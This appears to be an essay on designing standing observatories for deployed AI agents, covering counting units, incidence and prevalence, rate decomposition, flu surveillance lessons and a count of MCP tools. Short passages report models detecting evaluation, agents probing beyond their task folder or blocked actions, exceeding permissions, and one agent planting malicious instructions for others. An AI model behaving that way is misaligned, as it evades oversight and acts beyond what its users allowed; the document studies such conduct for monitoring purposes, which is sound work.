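# Designing Long-Running Observatories for Deployed AI Agents

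## What there is to measure in a population of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but it becomes one if it is connected to a mailbox and allowed to send email. Companies now run agents in customer service, research and software development, and individuals run them on their own computers. An observatory is a standing system that measures a population repeatedly by fixed methods and publishes comparable results over time. Health services run such systems for influenza, and statistical offices run them for employment. No system of similar reach exists for AI agents. Companies publish figures about their own agents, but nobody can add these up because one company may count entries in a register while another counts completed tasks.

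Definitions of an agent vary in breadth. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces, defines an agent as anything automated that reacts to its surroundings and acts in pursuit of its goals, which arguably includes a robot vacuum cleaner. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). A companion article, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed, and reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide a task among themselves. The distinction affects counts, because a coordinator with nine helpers is ten agents or one agentic system. A definition based on tools, which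 the AI developer Anthropic also uses when it analyses its usage records, is easier to apply than one based on goals because an observer can usually check whether a system has tools.

### One run, six counts

None of these definitions settles where one agent stops and the next begins. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with a story set in 2030, in which a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection and consults other companies' models. One of the agents involved connects the house to a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies might be one agent or eighteen. The paper proposes that the law group AIs by shared goals, because penalising one entity does not deter another with separate goals. Goals are hard to observe, but an observatory can count agents without them if it has a rule that two people would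 apply in the same way. The best rule depends on what the count is for.

An observatory can count at least six kinds of unit. It can count models, the trained networks such as GPT-5.2 that many products share. It can also count products, each of which combines a model with a harness, the software that assembles the model's instructions and carries out its tool calls. A configured agent is a product set up for a particular job, with its own instructions, tools and credentials. A running copy is a single execution of that configuration, and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that thousands of copies may run simultaneously. A session is a linked series of model outputs and tool calls directed at one piece of work. A tool call, one request by an agent to use a tool, is the smallest recorded unit of agent action.

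Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, has disclosed enough about one of its experiments to illustrate every level. For a week, its agents built a web browser without human intervention. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a root planner that divides up the work, subplanners that take over parts of it, and workers that write the code, each worker unaware of the larger system. This was a research run with no customers, but the same levels would appear in any company's deployment.

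| What one counts | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 or 2 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1, later GPT-5.2 |
| Products | 1 | a single harness |
| Configured agents | 3 | root planner, subplanner, worker |
| Running copies | about 2,000 | at the week's peak, from Willison's interview |
| Sessions | 1, or thousands | the whole browser, or each worker's task |
| Tool calls | 10 million | over the week, from Lin's account |

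It is unclear what counts as a session because "one piece of work" could describe either the whole browser or a single repair to it. Missing data is not the cause, since Lin's team logged every agent message, system action and command output with a timestamp. An observatory that reports incidents per session would have to write down which meaning it uses before it collects any data.

The choice of what to count also affects incident rates. Suppose one of Cursor's workers had deleted a file it should have left alone. That is one incident in one session, one per 2,000 running copies, or one per 10 million tool calls. All three figures are correct, but only the last would reassure a reader. The denominator also depends on how agents are designed. According to an announcement that Willison quotes, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can split one complex task among up to 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500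 tool calls. If users switched to such systems, incidents per agent would fall even if just as many tasks ended badly.

The configured agent in its setting is probably the most useful level for most comparisons of behaviour. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) writes it as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H is the harness, E is the environment in which the system acts, and U is the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Changing the commands available to an agent can change its results even if the model stays the same, so a result credited to the model may be due to the whole system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses much the same unit and identifies it by details that include the model version, the harness, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and the available tools, including any MCP servers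 (small programs that offer tools to agents through a common open standard). An agent with read-only credentials in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with live credentials.

The list also includes the time at which the configuration was in force, so every model update creates a new unit. A study meant to follow the same agents for a year might have none left by the end. Anyone who follows agents over time needs a looser rule, such as counting a deployment as the same as long as its owner and job don't change. The observatory can then log each change of model or tools as an event in that deployment's history.

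### Tests, audits, monitoring and observatories

A pre-release test examines one model or product before the public uses it, under conditions the tester controls. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), explains why such tests are not enough. The same input can produce different outputs, a test cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. An audit can examine a system already in use, but it typically compares one system with a standard on one date. A company's own monitoring may run continuously, but it covers only that company's systems, and the company uses it to fix them and seldom shares the results. An observatory measures a population of agents with many owners, and it must produce figures that readers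 can compare over time, such as from January to June.

Practitioners have not settled these boundaries. At the workshops behind the NIST report, one participant asked what the difference was between monitoring and an audit, and another said that third-party evaluations "are often one-off events".

There were three of those workshops, in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues put total attendance above 250, although the figures they list for the three (33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 people at the larger session) add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the statements from both sources into six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding question:

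- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant rules?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

This evidence covers what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't estimate how often anything goes wrong. The workshops also took place before much of the growth in agents that companies reported in 2026.

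The report's scope matters more for an observatory than its categories do. To keep the work tractable, Rao and colleagues cover an AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and leave out the wider ecosystem of adoption, model diffusion, and economic trends. Even the category of large-scale impacts concerns the properties of a system. This limit is sensible for a document about monitoring systems, but it excludes most of what an observatory is for. If every company answered all six questions about every agent it runs, the public would still not know how many agents exist or whether incidents per session are rising.

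Several of the difficulties that participants and papers described still apply: the overhead of tracking performance over long periods, the lack of agreed baselines, the difficulty of detecting drift, and the risk to users' privacy when somebody reads the logs. Identifiers attached to agents would ease some of these problems, but they are not yet standard.

### The terms of measurement

A stock is a quantity at one moment, and a flow is a quantity over a period. Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, from March 2026, reports both: the company could see more than 500,000 agents inside its own organisation (a stock), and they gave employees more than 65,000 responses a day (a flow). Even if every response came from a different agent, only about 13% of the agents would have answered anyone on an average day. Some of the rest may do background work that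 produces no response to an employee, but many are probably idle, and a headline count of agents includes them all. Stripe's *Minions* reports another kind of flow, more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week at the payments company. Each is a finished batch of code changes that Stripe's agents wrote and a human reviewed, and the weekly total can't be converted into a number of agents.

Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an event could have occurred, and it forms the denominator of a rate. The choice of exposure measure can determine whether a rate rises or falls, as figures for Microsoft's customers illustrate. The company's Agent 365 registry held nearly 40 million agents in July 2026, according to CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience*. By the October earnings call, which AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summarises, it held over 50 million,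 up more than 30% in a quarter, and the number of agent activities checked by Microsoft's auditing product had risen fivefold to over 7.6 billion. If incidents had tripled in the same quarter, the rate per registered agent would have risen by a factor of about 2.3 (3 ÷ 1.3), while the rate per audited activity would have fallen by 40% (3 ÷ 5 = 0.6). This calculation assumes that the registry and the audit log cover the same agents, which the published figures do not establish, but even with better data the two rates could diverge. An owner who wants to know how likely an agent is to cause trouble this quarter needs the rate per agent, while someone asking whether agents act more carefully than before needs the rate per activity.

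Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given moment, while incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. For a condition that is fairly rare and stable, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by average duration. If each month 10 of every 1,000 agents acquire a permission they should not have, and owners take three months on average to notice and remove it, about 30 in 1,000 agents will hold such a permission at any moment. If owners cut that average to one month, prevalence drops to about 10 in 1,000 with no change in incidence. Researchers who measure only prevalence therefore cannot distinguish better prevention from faster repair.

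Before it can estimate either quantity from a sample, an observatory needs a sampling frame, the list from which it draws the units to measure. Coverage error arises when the frame omits members of the population or lists them twice. A company's agent registry could serve as a frame, but it would miss any unregistered agents that staff ran on personal accounts. Coverage error can also vary over time, which distorts a trend more than a constant gap would. Amplifying (2026), a tracker of coding agents, estimated that Cursor's agent signed 376,000 public commits (saved code changes) in the week ending 25 October. This count is a lower bound, because Cursor's background agent signs its work but edits made through the company's editor appear under the developer's name. Cursor also began signing only in early 2026, and the tracker has almost no data on it before February. The series rises steeply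 in the spring because of this new labelling, as Amplifying warns, so it would mislead anyone who read it as a measure of use.

Once an observatory has a sampling frame, it can repeat a measurement in two ways. In a repeated cross-section, it draws a fresh sample each round, perhaps 1,000 agents from the registry every quarter. In a panel, it measures the same 1,000 agents each time. Suppose the share of agents able to make payments rises from 10% to 15%. Fresh samples will show the rise, but not whether owners gave old agents this ability or new agents arrived with it. A panel can distinguish the two. But a panel ages, because it includes no agents created after it began unless someone adds them, and it shrinks through attrition, the loss of members between rounds. Attrition is seldom random. Owners presumably retire the agents that work badly, so the remaining agents will look better on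 average each quarter even if none has improved.

Drift is a change over time in measured behaviour, whatever its cause. For example, a coding agent has drifted if it asks for confirmation before deleting files in 95 of 100 identical trials in March but in only 80 of 100 in June, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The vendor may have replaced the model, or the owner may have rewritten the instructions, but the trials alone are not enough to determine which.

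### When the average moves and the products do not

The overall incident rate in a population can rise while every product behaves as before, if usage shifts toward products with higher rates. For example, product A might have 1 incident per 1,000 sessions and product B might have 5. If A accounts for 80% of sessions and B for 20%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 per 1,000. If users then migrate until each product has half the sessions, the overall rate rises by two thirds, to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.0 per 1,000.

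The remedy is to split the change into a part due to shares and a part due to rates. Write *s* for a product's share of sessions and *r* for its incident rate, with 0 marking the earlier period and 1 the later:

$$R_1 - R_0 = \sum_i (s_{i,1} - s_{i,0})\, r_{i,0} \; + \; \sum_i s_{i,1}\,(r_{i,1} - r_{i,0})$$

The first sum multiplies each change in share by the earlier period's rate, and the second multiplies each change in rate by the later period's share. In the example, the first sum is (−0.3 × 1) + (0.3 × 5) = 1.2. The second is zero because no rate changed, so the whole rise comes from migration.

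The rise is real, in that users as a group meet more incidents per session than they did before. But the decomposition rules out the inference that the products became less safe. A regulator who acted on that inference would look for a fault in an update instead of investigating why people moved to B.

The choice of periods matters when shares and rates both change. If B's rate improves from 5 to 4 during the same migration, the overall rate rises by 0.7, from 1.8 to 2.5. With the formula above, shifting shares contribute +1.2 and changing rates −0.5. If we instead multiply the changes in share by the later rates and the changes in rate by the earlier shares, the contributions are +0.9 and −0.2. The total is the same, but B's improvement looks less than half as large. Both versions are valid, so an observatory has to pick one in advance and keep to it to avoid choosing the more flattering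 result each quarter.

New products, which are common in this market, are a further difficulty. They have no earlier rate to put into the first sum, so the observatory must report them on a separate line or adopt some convention for them. Calculating only by product can also hide changes in the mix of tasks. If customers begin to give product A harder jobs, its rate may rise for that reason, but the calculation will count the rise as a change in A's behaviour. Splitting by task as well would reveal the cause, provided that somebody has recorded the tasks.

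Even the simple formula requires the share and rate of every product in two periods, and an observatory must solve four design problems to get them. It must decide which agents to sample when no complete list exists. It must decide which agents to follow from one round to the next, given that agents multiply, change components and disappear. It must be able to detect changes in behaviour and distinguish them from changes in labelling, changes in the mix of users, and chance variation. Finally, it must get access to the data, most of which are in the logs of companies that have reasons to keep them private.

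## Influenza surveillance: counting cases without seeing most of them

Health agencies have dealt with versions of these problems in influenza for decades. Nobody has a list of infected people, most of them never see a doctor, the virus keeps changing, and the records sit in thousands of separate clinics and hospitals. Yet the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes national figures every week. On 30 November 2026, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) put the season so far at no fewer than 4.6 million illnesses, 61,000 hospitalizations and 3,400 deaths. CDC estimated these totals from several partial sources, each with known faults.

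### How one week's figures come together

About 4,000 doctors' practices and clinics voluntarily report to a network called ILINet. For each week, Sunday to Saturday, they report their visits for influenza-like illness and their visits for any reason. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* defines influenza-like illness as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough, a sore throat or both. A clinic can apply this definition without a laboratory test, but patients with Covid-19 or many other infections also meet it. CDC compares the national share of visits for influenza-like illness with a baseline, which is the average share in the quiet weeks of the three previous seasons plus two standard deviations. The baseline for the 2025–26 season was 3.1%.

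About 300 clinical laboratories report how many specimens they tested and how many contained influenza. These counts track the timing and intensity of the season. Another 100 or so public health laboratories identify the type of virus. They often receive specimens that have already tested positive elsewhere, so the share that test positive is a poor measure of how common influenza is, and CDC presents the two sets of results separately. In the week ending 21 November, public health laboratories subtyped 567 influenza A viruses, of which 560 were H1N1 and one was H5, the bird flu type.

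Hospital and death records add information about severity. About 5,500 acute care hospitals must report their influenza admissions weekly as a condition of taking part in federal health insurance programmes. A smaller network, FluSurv-NET, collects details of patients with confirmed influenza in areas with about 10% of the US population. CDC receives death certificates through state offices and revises its figures for recent weeks as more arrive.

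CDC asks for each week's reports by the following Tuesday afternoon and normally publishes on Friday. The report for the week ending 7 November 2026 came out six days later. The one for the week ending 21 November took nine days, presumably because of Thanksgiving. Reports of children's deaths can arrive weeks after the death because each one needs an investigation.

Clinics also report late. An early version of CDC's *Percentage of Visits for Influenza-Like-Illness Reported by ILINet 2025-2026 Season* listed 68,779 influenza-like visits out of 2,269,476 for Thanksgiving week in 2025, while a later CDC table listed 70,418 out of 2,302,653. The count of influenza-like visits grew by 2.4%, but their share of all visits rose only from 3.03% to 3.06%, because late reports add to both the influenza-like visits and the total.

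The denominator was also misleading that week. In the early table, influenza-like visits were up 5% on the week before, while total visits were down 14%, probably because people put off routine appointments over the holiday. The influenza-like share of visits rose from 2.5% to 3.0%, but it would have been about 2.6% if total visits had held steady. An observatory that divided agent incidents by sessions could see a similar jump whenever offices closed and routine work stopped.

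Other countries run their own systems, and the World Health Organization (WHO) links their laboratories. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) reports that the network includes seven collaborating centres in six countries, which help detect new strains and guide the composition of vaccines. The network's bulletin, *Global Respiratory Virus Activity* (2026), gives the share of specimens that test positive, which was below 10% worldwide in the week ending 12 July. But countries monitor these viruses in different ways, as WHO warns, so a difference between two countries' rates may only reflect who gets tested. The network is more useful for learning which viruses are circulating than for comparing how many people have them.

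### Compulsory, sentinel and syndromic reporting

Compulsory case reporting requires doctors or laboratories to report every case that meets a definition. The United States uses it for events that are rare and serious enough to investigate one by one, such as influenza deaths in children (since 2004) and human infections with new influenza A viruses (since 2007). A single report can start an investigation, and the count should be nearly complete. The method stops working when cases multiply. During the H1N1 pandemic of 2009, states at first reported individual cases, but CDC discontinued those counts on 24 July. CIDRAP's *CDC estimates cases in H1N1 first wave at up to 5.7 million* (2009) reported that CDC did so because of the burden of testing on the medical system.

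Sentinel surveillance, the approach used by ILINet and FluSurv-NET, closely follows a limited number of chosen reporters. Trends are fairly easy to interpret because largely the same sites report each week and their denominators are known. An agency can also ask a few sites for details that it could not demand from everyone. But the sites may differ from the rest of the country, and they can easily miss a rare event.

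Syndromic surveillance counts symptoms without waiting for a diagnosis, which makes it fast. About 83% of US emergency departments send data to CDC's syndromic programme, often within 24 hours, and agencies can run statistical alarms on such data to catch outbreaks early. However, the data leave the cause uncertain, since a rise in fevers and coughs could come from any of several viruses. A system can also combine methods, as ILINet does by collecting symptom-based counts from sentinel providers.

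### From reported cases to estimated cases

Epidemiologists picture influenza cases as a pyramid, with deaths at the tip, hospital patients in the middle, and people with symptoms at the broad base. CDC notes that many people at the base recover within two weeks and never seek care. Surveillance captures the upper levels best, so epidemiologists have to calculate the size of the base.

*Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009* (Reed, Angulo and colleagues, 2009) makes that calculation for the first months of the pandemic. States had reported 43,677 confirmed cases by 23 July. A sick person was included in that count only if five things happened in turn, and the researchers estimated how often each did. The table gives their ranges for patients outside hospital after 12 May, the largest group.

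| Step | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The sick person seeks care | 42–58% | 50% |
| The doctor takes a specimen | 19–34% | 26.5% |
| The specimen goes for confirmatory testing | 5–15% | 10% |
| The test detects the virus | 90–100% | 95% |
| The result reaches CDC | 95–100% | 97.5% |

Multiplying the midpoints gives the share of illnesses that ended up in the count:

$$0.50 \times 0.265 \times 0.10 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \approx 0.0123$$

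Each reported case therefore represented about 81 illnesses (1 ÷ 0.0123), so the 33,909 cases reported in this group represented about 2.8 million. Reed and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges instead of using midpoints, and got a median multiplier of 84. After adding the earlier cases and the hospital patients, they estimated 3.0 million illnesses in total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 5.7 million.

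Much of that uncertainty comes from the proportion of specimens sent for confirmatory testing. If 5% were sent, the midpoint calculation would give a multiplier of 163, and if 15% were, it would give 54. No survey had measured this proportion for the later period. The researchers lowered an earlier estimate of 20–30% because, by 12 May, new guidance had told doctors to concentrate testing on hospital patients. This raised the median multiplier from 33 to 84. Even if the number of people ill had stayed the same, reported cases would have fallen by about 60%, and anyone who read the raw counts as a trend would have concluded that the epidemic was fading.

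CDC says it now starts from the hospital admission rate in FluSurv-NET areas, corrects it for missed cases, applies it to the US population, and multiplies the result by one ratio to get illnesses and by another to get deaths. The correction for missed cases rests on audits of patients' records. In *Estimating Influenza Disease Burden from Population-Based Surveillance Data in the United States*, Reed, Chaves and colleagues (2015) collected records for 5,458 patients with respiratory infections in one winter and 2,506 in the next, to find out how many had been tested for influenza and how reliable the tests were. They concluded that the true number of hospitalizations was 2.1 times the reported number for children, 3.2 times for adults under 65 and 5.3 times for older people. At individual sites, the multiplier ranged from 1.2 to more than 10. Patients who died were also less likely to have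 been tested than those who survived, so the most severe cases were easier to miss.

These corrections go out of date. CDC still cites the 2009 study for the ratio of illnesses to hospitalizations, and its figures on how many people seek care come from a 2010 survey. The estimate of at least 32 million illnesses in the 2025–26 season, from CDC's report for late May 2026, therefore depends partly on measurements more than fifteen years old. Testing data can lag by two years. CDC's *Preliminary Estimated Flu Disease Burden 2025-2026 Flu Season* acknowledges that if doctors test more than they used to, the early estimates may be too high until the newer data arrive.

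### Criteria for a good surveillance system

Public health bodies judge a surveillance system partly by its sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects. The multiplier of 5.3 for older hospital patients implies a sensitivity of about 19%. That would be a serious defect in a medical test, but a surveillance system with low sensitivity is still useful if someone measures the sensitivity from time to time. Otherwise, it could change unnoticed and make the trend in cases unreliable.

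Predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, and it depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a program that reads agent logs catches 95% of the sessions in which an agent exceeded its permissions, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If agents exceed their permissions in one session in 1,000, then among 100,000 sessions the program will flag 95 real cases and 999 false ones, a predictive value of about 9%. If they do so in one session in ten, the same program will have a predictive value of 91%. ILINet's definition has the same weakness in summer, when few people with a fever and a cough have influenza.

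Timeliness is the delay before a figure becomes usable, which in the US system ranges from a day for emergency visits to about two years for final burden estimates. Representativeness is how closely the reporting sites resemble the whole population. CDC weights ILINet's figures by state population, but it warns that the sites within a state may over-represent some groups. Stability means the system collects and delivers data without interruption. The number of ILINet sites that report varies, so CDC adjusts local baselines every week to match the sites that reported.

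What a measure tracks can change even if the reports keep arriving. CDC used to follow the share of deaths that involved pneumonia or influenza. Once Covid-19 was causing many of the pneumonia deaths, this share no longer tracked influenza well. CDC added Covid-19 deaths to the measure in 2020–21, but changes in it were then often due to Covid-19. Since 2023–24, CDC has also shown deaths with influenza listed on the death certificate. CDC acknowledges that this figure undercounts influenza deaths, but its trend is easier to interpret.

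### Google Flu Trends

In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which tried to produce CDC's clinic figures faster by using Google searches. Engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from CDC's records of doctor visits and kept the terms that matched best. They then used the volume of those searches to estimate the current share of visits for influenza-like illness.

Google Flu Trends missed the 2009 pandemic, which began in spring, and Google revised the model that year. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the revised model overestimated influenza in 100 of 108 weeks. The overestimate exceeded 50% in the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that the model's estimates were more than double CDC's.

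*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) identified two faults. One was that there were so many search terms and so few data points that some terms were bound to match by coincidence. The engineers had already had to remove searches about high school basketball, which has the same season as influenza. The first version had partly learned to detect winter, which would explain why it missed a pandemic in spring.

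The other fault was in the search engine, which Google kept changing for commercial reasons. In 2011 it began suggesting further searches, and by early 2012 it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Either change could increase searches about influenza even if the number of cases stayed the same. The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial because Google never published the model's list of search terms. But searches for influenza treatments, and for how to tell influenza from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. Media panic, the usual explanation at the time, could not account for two years of overestimates.

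Although the CDC's data arrived more slowly, a simple projection from its old figures had an average error about a third smaller than Google's, and combining the two cut Google's error by more than half. The searches were therefore useful as long as somebody kept correcting them against clinic data. Most data on agents, like Google's search data, come from a company that produces them for its own purposes and can change how it does so at any time. The spring jump in Cursor's signed commits came from such a change.

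### How far the comparison with agents holds

Several parts of influenza surveillance would work for agents with little change. A case definition might be "the agent deleted a file that the task did not require and the user had not approved", which two reviewers could apply to the same log and usually agree. Twenty companies could act as sentinel sites, each reporting weekly how many sessions it ran and how many met the definition. Compulsory reports could cover the few most serious events, and automated systems could quickly count warning signs, such as users stopping an agent midway.

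Agent incidents also form a pyramid, because a user has to notice and report each one, and somebody then has to record the report. They should be easier to measure in one respect, since an agent's actions typically leave a log, while a mild case of influenza usually leaves no record. An auditor with access to a random sample of logs could find unreported incidents and calculate a multiplier, much as Reed, Chaves and colleagues did with hospital records.

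Influenza is a weaker comparison for how fast agents' behaviour can change. It passes from person to person and takes weeks to move through a country, so old CDC figures predict the current week fairly well. A vendor can replace the model behind millions of agents overnight, and a report that appears six days later may describe behaviour that no longer exists. Contaminated food is a better comparison here. Everyone who ate from the same batch may fall ill within days without infecting anyone else, so investigators look for a common supplier. Some faults might still spread by contact, for instance if one agent leaves a malicious instruction in a document that other agents read.

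Copying also creates a statistical problem. Unlike a thousand patients, who are all different people, a thousand copies of an agent share one model and may all fail on the same task. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) gave 106 agents, built on nine models, the same 20 data-analysis tasks, and 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. If every answer had been an independent draw with that error rate, two agents would have disagreed, one right and one wrong, about 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Two agents built on the same model disagreed on the same task only 19% of the time. Part of the gap arises because some tasks are harder for every agent, but it still means that 1,000 copies provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated agents would.

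### Proposals to apply epidemiology to AI

Researchers published several such proposals in 2026. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares AI systems to pathogens because both affect populations of unknown size and are reported patchily. It cautions that rising incident counts combine the effects of media attention and growing use with any change in how dangerous each use is. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead treats AI as something that affects people's health, like air pollution, so the population it would study is people.

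*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the proposal closest to influenza surveillance. Its method would correct incident counts for reporting delays, amount of use and media attention, then place each type of incident in one of six phases, which include "rapid expansion" and "endemic and mitigated". The method did badly in the researchers' own test, which compared an incident database that relies on the media with the reports California requires companies to file for every collision when they test self-driving cars. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and the phases assigned from each series separately agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance.

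A multiplier could not correct such a series, because it works only if the share of events that get reported is fairly steady or somebody measures how it changes. Abraham and colleagues accept that the statistics are inadequate by themselves and recommend that expert panels use them to help assign the phases. Their evidence for this approach is weak. They show that a reader of the incident reports could identify important moments in the deployment of self-driving cars in California, but they already had the collision data when they did this, and they did not test the method with an independent panel.

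Jiang and Colditz propose a cohort study, which follows the same individuals and records what they do and what happens to them afterwards. They base the design on the Nurses' Health Study, which followed more than 100,000 American nurses and helped to establish the harms of smoking. They treat an agent's underlying model as its genes and the number of tasks it has completed as its age. In a trial of the design, 200 agents each worked through 18 tasks in a test environment. The researchers recorded "curiosity", which meant opening files in the task folder that the task did not need, and "probing", which meant going outside the folder or trying something that the environment blocked.

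Agents probed in 18% of tasks. The odds of probing were about twice as high if the agent had already shown curiosity in the same task (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity would avoid a quarter of the probing if curiosity causes probing. That is a large assumption, since both are ways of looking around and the same thing may prompt both. If so, blocking access to the extra files might have no effect on probing.

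They also state that these results show what the design can estimate, not how deployed agents behave. Every agent in the trial finished every task, whereas some agents in a deployed cohort would drop out. The comparison with genes would also be hard to maintain, because a nurse keeps the same genes for life but a company may change the model behind its agent several times a year.

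## A count of 177,000 agent tools: finding a list to sample from

CDC can work from a list of clinics, but nobody keeps a comparable list of AI agents. The largest public substitute is a list of tools made for agents. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, counted 177,436 of these tools in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Developers published them between November 2024 and February 2026 as part of 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs that connect agents to tools.

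An agent can act only through its tools, so a list of tools gives some idea of what agents can do. We can't use the list to count agents, because a million agents might use one server and none might use another.

### How Stein built the list

Stein searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, GitHub's version of a bookmark. This search produced 16,956 of the servers in the final list, and another 2,437 came from Smithery, a commercial directory. Stein also checked two lists of prominent servers and found that all 1,366 servers on them were already in the other two sources. This is good evidence that few prominent servers are missing, but it doesn't show how many obscure ones are.

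The sources returned 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to read the documentation and filter out anything that was not an MCP server. Servers without clearly described tools were also removed. About 26% of the candidates remained. Nobody ran the servers at this stage, so the list relies on their documentation.

Stein read each server's documentation only once, on 1 October 2025 for servers created before that date and on 1 February 2026 for newer ones. This affects the estimate that public tools multiplied 36-fold, from 4,888 in January 2025. If a developer added a tool in September to a server created in January, the tool counts from January, which makes growth look slower. Servers that their owners deleted before October are presumably missing, which makes growth look faster.

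### What the tools do

Claude sorted the tools into three classes. Perception tools (51% of the total) obtain information, such as by reading a file or searching for tickets. Reasoning tools (13%) process information, as a calculator does. Action tools (36%) change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency.

Stein also matched tools to occupations through O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes 18,796 work tasks. That is too many for a model to choose from at once, so Stein grouped the tasks into 400 clusters and the clusters into 12 broad domains. Claude picked a domain, then a cluster within it, then a task, so it considered about 92 options in total. The choice of task was often doubtful, so the main results use only the domains. Software and other IT work accounted for 67% of tools, and business management, finance and customer service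 accounted for 18%.

To check these labels, 14 people with a master's degree or doctorate in machine learning labelled random samples without seeing Claude's answers. Six labelled 100 servers each, and eight labelled 100 tools each. The table shows how often they agreed with Claude and how closely they agreed with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

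| Label | Agreement with Claude | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Occupational domain of a tool | 74% | 0.57 |
| Occupational domain of a server | 78% | 0.32 |
| General or narrow purpose | 72% | 0.3 |

The first label is the most trustworthy. Calling every tool a perception tool would have matched Claude only about half the time, and 81% is well above that. The 78% for servers is weaker evidence, because Claude put 68% of servers in the software domain, so answering "software" every time would have done nearly as well. People also often disagreed with each other about what counts as general purpose, so the category probably needs a clearer definition.

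Stein also looked for signs of AI help in the servers' own code, such as a coding agent's signature on a change or an agent's settings file. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Some of this rise comes from better labelling. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 69% of the servers with detected AI help, and it came out only in late February 2025. Before that, a developer who copied code from a chatbot would usually have left no trace. Stein also ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85, of which Stein's method had caught only 24. Some disagreement is natural because the detector examines documentation and Stein's method examines the history of the code, but the true share of servers made with AI help is probably higher than the reported share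 throughout the period.

### Downloads as a stand-in for use

Stein could match 3,854 of the servers, which contain 24% of the tools, to monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main sites for installing JavaScript and Python packages. Servers for software and IT work received 90% of the downloads. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because people downloaded servers that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

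Stein counts one download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has 15 tools that edit files and 5 that read them, 1,000 downloads become 15,000 uses of action tools and 5,000 of perception tools, even if agents only ever read. Each server also has a single list of tools for the whole period, so its mix of tools never changes. In the decomposition from the first section, the entire rise from 27% to 65% therefore comes from shifting shares, as people moved to servers with more action tools. Only someone with records of the calls, such as an agent's developer, can tell whether agents also call action tools more often.

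Thirteen servers account for 79% of the npm downloads, and thirteen account for 43% of the PyPI downloads. Mislabelling one popular server could distort the trend more than hundreds of errors elsewhere, and random samples of 100 would include few of the popular ones. Checking those 26 entries by hand would improve the estimate of the trend more than labelling another thousand at random. The trend's starting point is also unreliable, because the protocol came out in November 2024 and there were still only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million in February 2026.

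Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. A company that starts 500 fresh virtual machines a day may download the same server 500 times, while a person who installs it once and uses it every hour counts once. Installations from a company's private copy don't count at all. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software made up 80% of uses in Smithery's own count, which includes servers that run remotely, so the download data seem to overrepresent programmers.

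I find the direction of the shift towards action tools believable, but the exact percentages depend too much on these conventions to serve as a baseline.

### The trial with financial authorities

Stein's list was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, within a longer collaboration between the Institute and the Bank of England. One concern for regulators is that agents might make risky payments at scale, especially in cryptocurrency, where there is less oversight and payments are harder to reverse. For the trial, Claude graded servers from 0 to 4. A server scored 0 if it had no payment functions, 1 if it could only display payment information, 2 if it could create a payment request, 3 if it could pay through a company such as PayPal, and 4 if it could pay directly, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet. Six people who repeated the exercise agreed with Claude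 83% of the time.

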